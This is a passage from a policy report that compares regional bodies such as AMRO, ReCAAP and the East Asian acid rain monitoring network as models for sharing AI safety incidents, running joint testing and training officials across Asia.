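*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), a University of Cambridge study, is more optimistic about forums like APEC. It analysed 327 official documents and press releases on AI from 2015 to 2024: 72 from APEC, 85 from ASEAN, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20. The researchers used a large language model to help sort the texts by theme, then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand. They also used network analysis to map how the themes were connected.

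All four groups shared ten priorities, including education, work, gender equality, climate and international cooperation, but they often proposed different ways to pursue them. To reduce bias, for example, APEC favoured trials under a regulator's supervision, ASEAN asked organisations to build in safeguards, and the G20 wanted more varied training data. Turobov and colleagues call this "functional equivalence" and conclude that governments can cooperate without adopting identical rules. They advise starting from shared problems instead of abstract principles, and regard training as part of governance.

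This supports a modest regional programme in which Vietnam keeps its binding law and Singapore keeps its voluntary frameworks. But the study compares only what governments wrote, so it cannot show that the different methods work equally well. It also describes ASEAN as mandating fairness safeguards, although the sentence it quotes comes from ASEAN's voluntary guide. Functional equivalence is little help in joint testing, which requires identical settings and scoring rules.

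In the study's counts, "AI risks" was among the fifteen most frequent themes for the African Union and the G20 but not for APEC or ASEAN, which is a reason for caution about either as a host. Cybersecurity made the list for ASEAN but not for APEC. The documents predate both the AI Initiative and ASEAN AI Safe, so the emphasis may have changed, though the Shenzhen texts suggest that APEC's has not changed much.

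### The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office

Three older bodies show how China and Japan have managed to work together on technical problems. The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO) grew out of the 1997 financial crisis, when investors pulled their money from Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lent to all three on conditions that many people in the region resented. Japan proposed an Asian Monetary Fund, but the United States and the IMF opposed it, and China did not support it.

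In 2000, the finance ministers of ASEAN Plus Three agreed to the Chiang Mai Initiative, under which pairs of central banks promised to lend each other foreign currency in a crisis. In 2010, the governments merged these promises into a single $120 billion arrangement, which they later doubled. They opened the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO) in Singapore in 2011 to watch for signs of trouble, and it became an international organisation in 2016.

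China and Japan each wanted to be the largest contributor. They settled on 32% each, with Hong Kong's share counted in China's, while South Korea pledged 16% and the ASEAN states 20%. They also divided the first director's term between a Chinese and a Japanese official. Fundamental changes require consensus, but a decision to lend needs only two-thirds of the weighted votes, so neither China nor Japan can block a loan alone. An AI body could similarly require consensus on its purpose but let a majority decide whether to issue a warning.

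The United States is outside AMRO because it does not belong to ASEAN Plus Three. Taiwan is also outside, despite holding some of the world's largest currency reserves. Hong Kong takes part as "Hong Kong, China", which shows that Taiwan is excluded for political reasons and not by a technical rule about statehood.

AMRO's economists visit each member regularly and discuss figures that the government may not publish. They then issue reports on most members, with the government's agreement. This has given the region a respected research office, but no member drew on the emergency money in its first 15 years. When South Korea ran short of dollars in 2008, it turned to the US Federal Reserve instead of its Chiang Mai partners. Governments may likewise value a regional office's AI research but still ask Washington, or the developer, for help in an emergency.

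### The anti-piracy agreement and its centre in Singapore

In October 1999 pirates hijacked the *Alondra Rainbow*, a Japanese-owned cargo ship, and set its crew adrift. Japan, which imports much of its oil through the Strait of Malacca, proposed a regional agreement against piracy in 2001. Sixteen Asian governments finished negotiating the Regional Cooperation Agreement on Combating Piracy and Armed Robbery against Ships in Asia (ReCAAP) in 2004, and it took effect in 2006.

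Relations between Tokyo and Beijing were poor in those years, largely because Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi kept visiting a shrine that honours convicted war criminals among Japan's war dead. China still joined the agreement. Its trade used the same waters, and the agreement gave no government the right to patrol or make arrests in another's territory. This is the most encouraging precedent for AI safety work during the present dispute over the defence of Taiwan, though that dispute is more dangerous than the one over the shrine.

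Each member names one agency, often its coast guard, as its contact point. When somebody attacks a ship, the contact point reports the incident to an information centre in Singapore. The centre's staff check the details, grade the incident by how violent it was and what the attackers took, and alert the other members. They also publish regular reports that shipping companies can use to plan their routes. Members receive the same facts in the same format, and each decides how to respond.

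Indonesia and Malaysia helped negotiate the agreement but did not join, although much of the strait lies in their waters. Analysts usually attribute this to concerns about sovereignty and to rivalry over where to put the centre. Malaysia already hosted a separate piracy reporting centre run by the shipping industry. Both countries have still cooperated informally with the agreement's centre. The United States joined in 2014, and several European states have joined at various times. Taiwan has one of the world's largest shipping companies but cannot join, because the agreement is open only to states.

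Piracy in the strait fell sharply in the mid-2000s, but the centre deserves only part of the credit. Attacks were falling before it opened, and Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore had begun coordinated patrols in 2004. The centre's clearest achievement is a reliable record of attacks that both governments and companies use.

An AI incident centre could handle short warnings in almost the same way. But Malaysia already hosts ASEAN AI Safe, so putting a separate incident centre in Singapore could revive the same rivalry. The founders could avoid this by making the centre part of the Kuala Lumpur secretariat, or by having Singapore's existing cybersecurity team work for it.

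### The acid rain network

The Acid Deposition Monitoring Network in East Asia (EANET) began with Japanese worries that pollution from coal burning in neighbouring countries would fall on Japan as acid rain. Japan's environment agency started holding expert meetings in 1993. A trial phase followed in 1998 and regular monitoring in 2001. The network's 13 members are China, Japan, South Korea, Mongolia, Russia and eight ASEAN states.

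China had good reason to be wary of a network that might be used to blame it for its neighbours' pollution. The members made joining easier by measuring the pollution that fell in each country without tracing its source. Japan also paid a large part of the cost. Singapore, Brunei, North Korea and Taiwan are not members. The UN's environment programme provides the secretariat, which makes it very hard for Taiwan to take part.

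Members run their own monitoring stations using common manuals and send the data to a centre in Niigata, Japan, which checks and publishes them. The centre also tests the laboratories by sending each one artificial rainwater of known composition and comparing the results. If one laboratory's results are consistently high, its staff can correct the fault before anyone draws conclusions about the weather from them.

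AI safety institutes could use this method to correct the uneven marking in the multilingual test. A coordinating institute could send every reviewer the same 50 answers, translated where necessary, and compare their marks with agreed ones to see who was too strict or too lenient. China and Taiwan could use the same published set without attending the same meeting.

EANET has produced more than two decades of comparable measurements and trained many specialists. Similar monitoring in Europe led to a treaty on cutting emissions, but EANET has not. China's sulphur emissions later fell steeply, but mainly because its government wanted cleaner air at home. Monitoring without assigning blame brought the rivals together but limited what they could achieve. An AI network that agreed never to name a faulty model would probably have the same problem, so members should settle at the start which results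 they will publish.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A regional centre for AI safety would depend on national reporting laws, because private developers hold much of the evidence about AI and may prefer to keep quiet, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach. Information about rainwater or attacks on ships is easier to obtain, since collecting rainwater doesn't require a company's permission and a captain under attack has every reason to call for help.

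Unlike piracy and acid rain, AI is a source of economic and military power, so states will suspect that a partner's safety proposal is an attempt to slow them down. Some AI safety information is also dangerous to share, which is not true of rainfall readings.

The older bodies also took years to set up. ReCAAP took about five years to go from proposal to operation, and EANET took about eight. The leading AI models of late 2026 will be obsolete long before a new body could start work on that timescale. An AI programme would have to begin under a temporary arrangement while its members negotiated a permanent one.

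The balance of power between Japan and China has also changed. Japan led the creation of ReCAAP and EANET when its economy was much larger than China's. China's economy overtook Japan's in 2010, around the time the two countries agreed on equal shares in the currency fund. China would probably expect more than an equal share now, and Japan would find it difficult to accept a smaller one.

### Matching hosts to the work

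ASEAN Plus Three has the most important members for sharing information. Its governments could copy ReCAAP's contact points and grading system, and leave the daily work to ASEAN's cybersecurity team. American developers and Taiwan would need a separate link, perhaps through the computer emergency response teams that already exchange warnings. Reports about military systems belong with the defence ministers' working groups.

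None of the five bodies is suited to joint testing, because they have no evaluators and any government could block an awkward result. The safety institutes should keep this work and check one another's results, as EANET's laboratories do. The secretariat in Seoul could still host workshops for Chinese, Japanese and South Korean testers when political relations allow.

APEC is the best place to agree on common terms and a form for reporting incidents, because China, Taiwan and the United States could all help to write them. After the argument over "AI" and "SI", APEC should begin with a narrow subject such as scams and let economies opt in, as they did with the privacy rules. ASEAN would then have to introduce the form to its four members that are not in APEC. The institutes should keep responsibility for detailed testing standards.

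Training is the easiest task to assign to an existing body. APEC's AI Initiative already covers it, Xi has pledged money for cooperation, and Taiwan's specialists could both teach and learn in APEC courses. ASEAN Plus Three could run similar courses for Cambodia, Laos and Timor-Leste, which need them most. Both bodies could use the same teaching material, so that officials trained in one programme can understand test reports written by those trained in the other.
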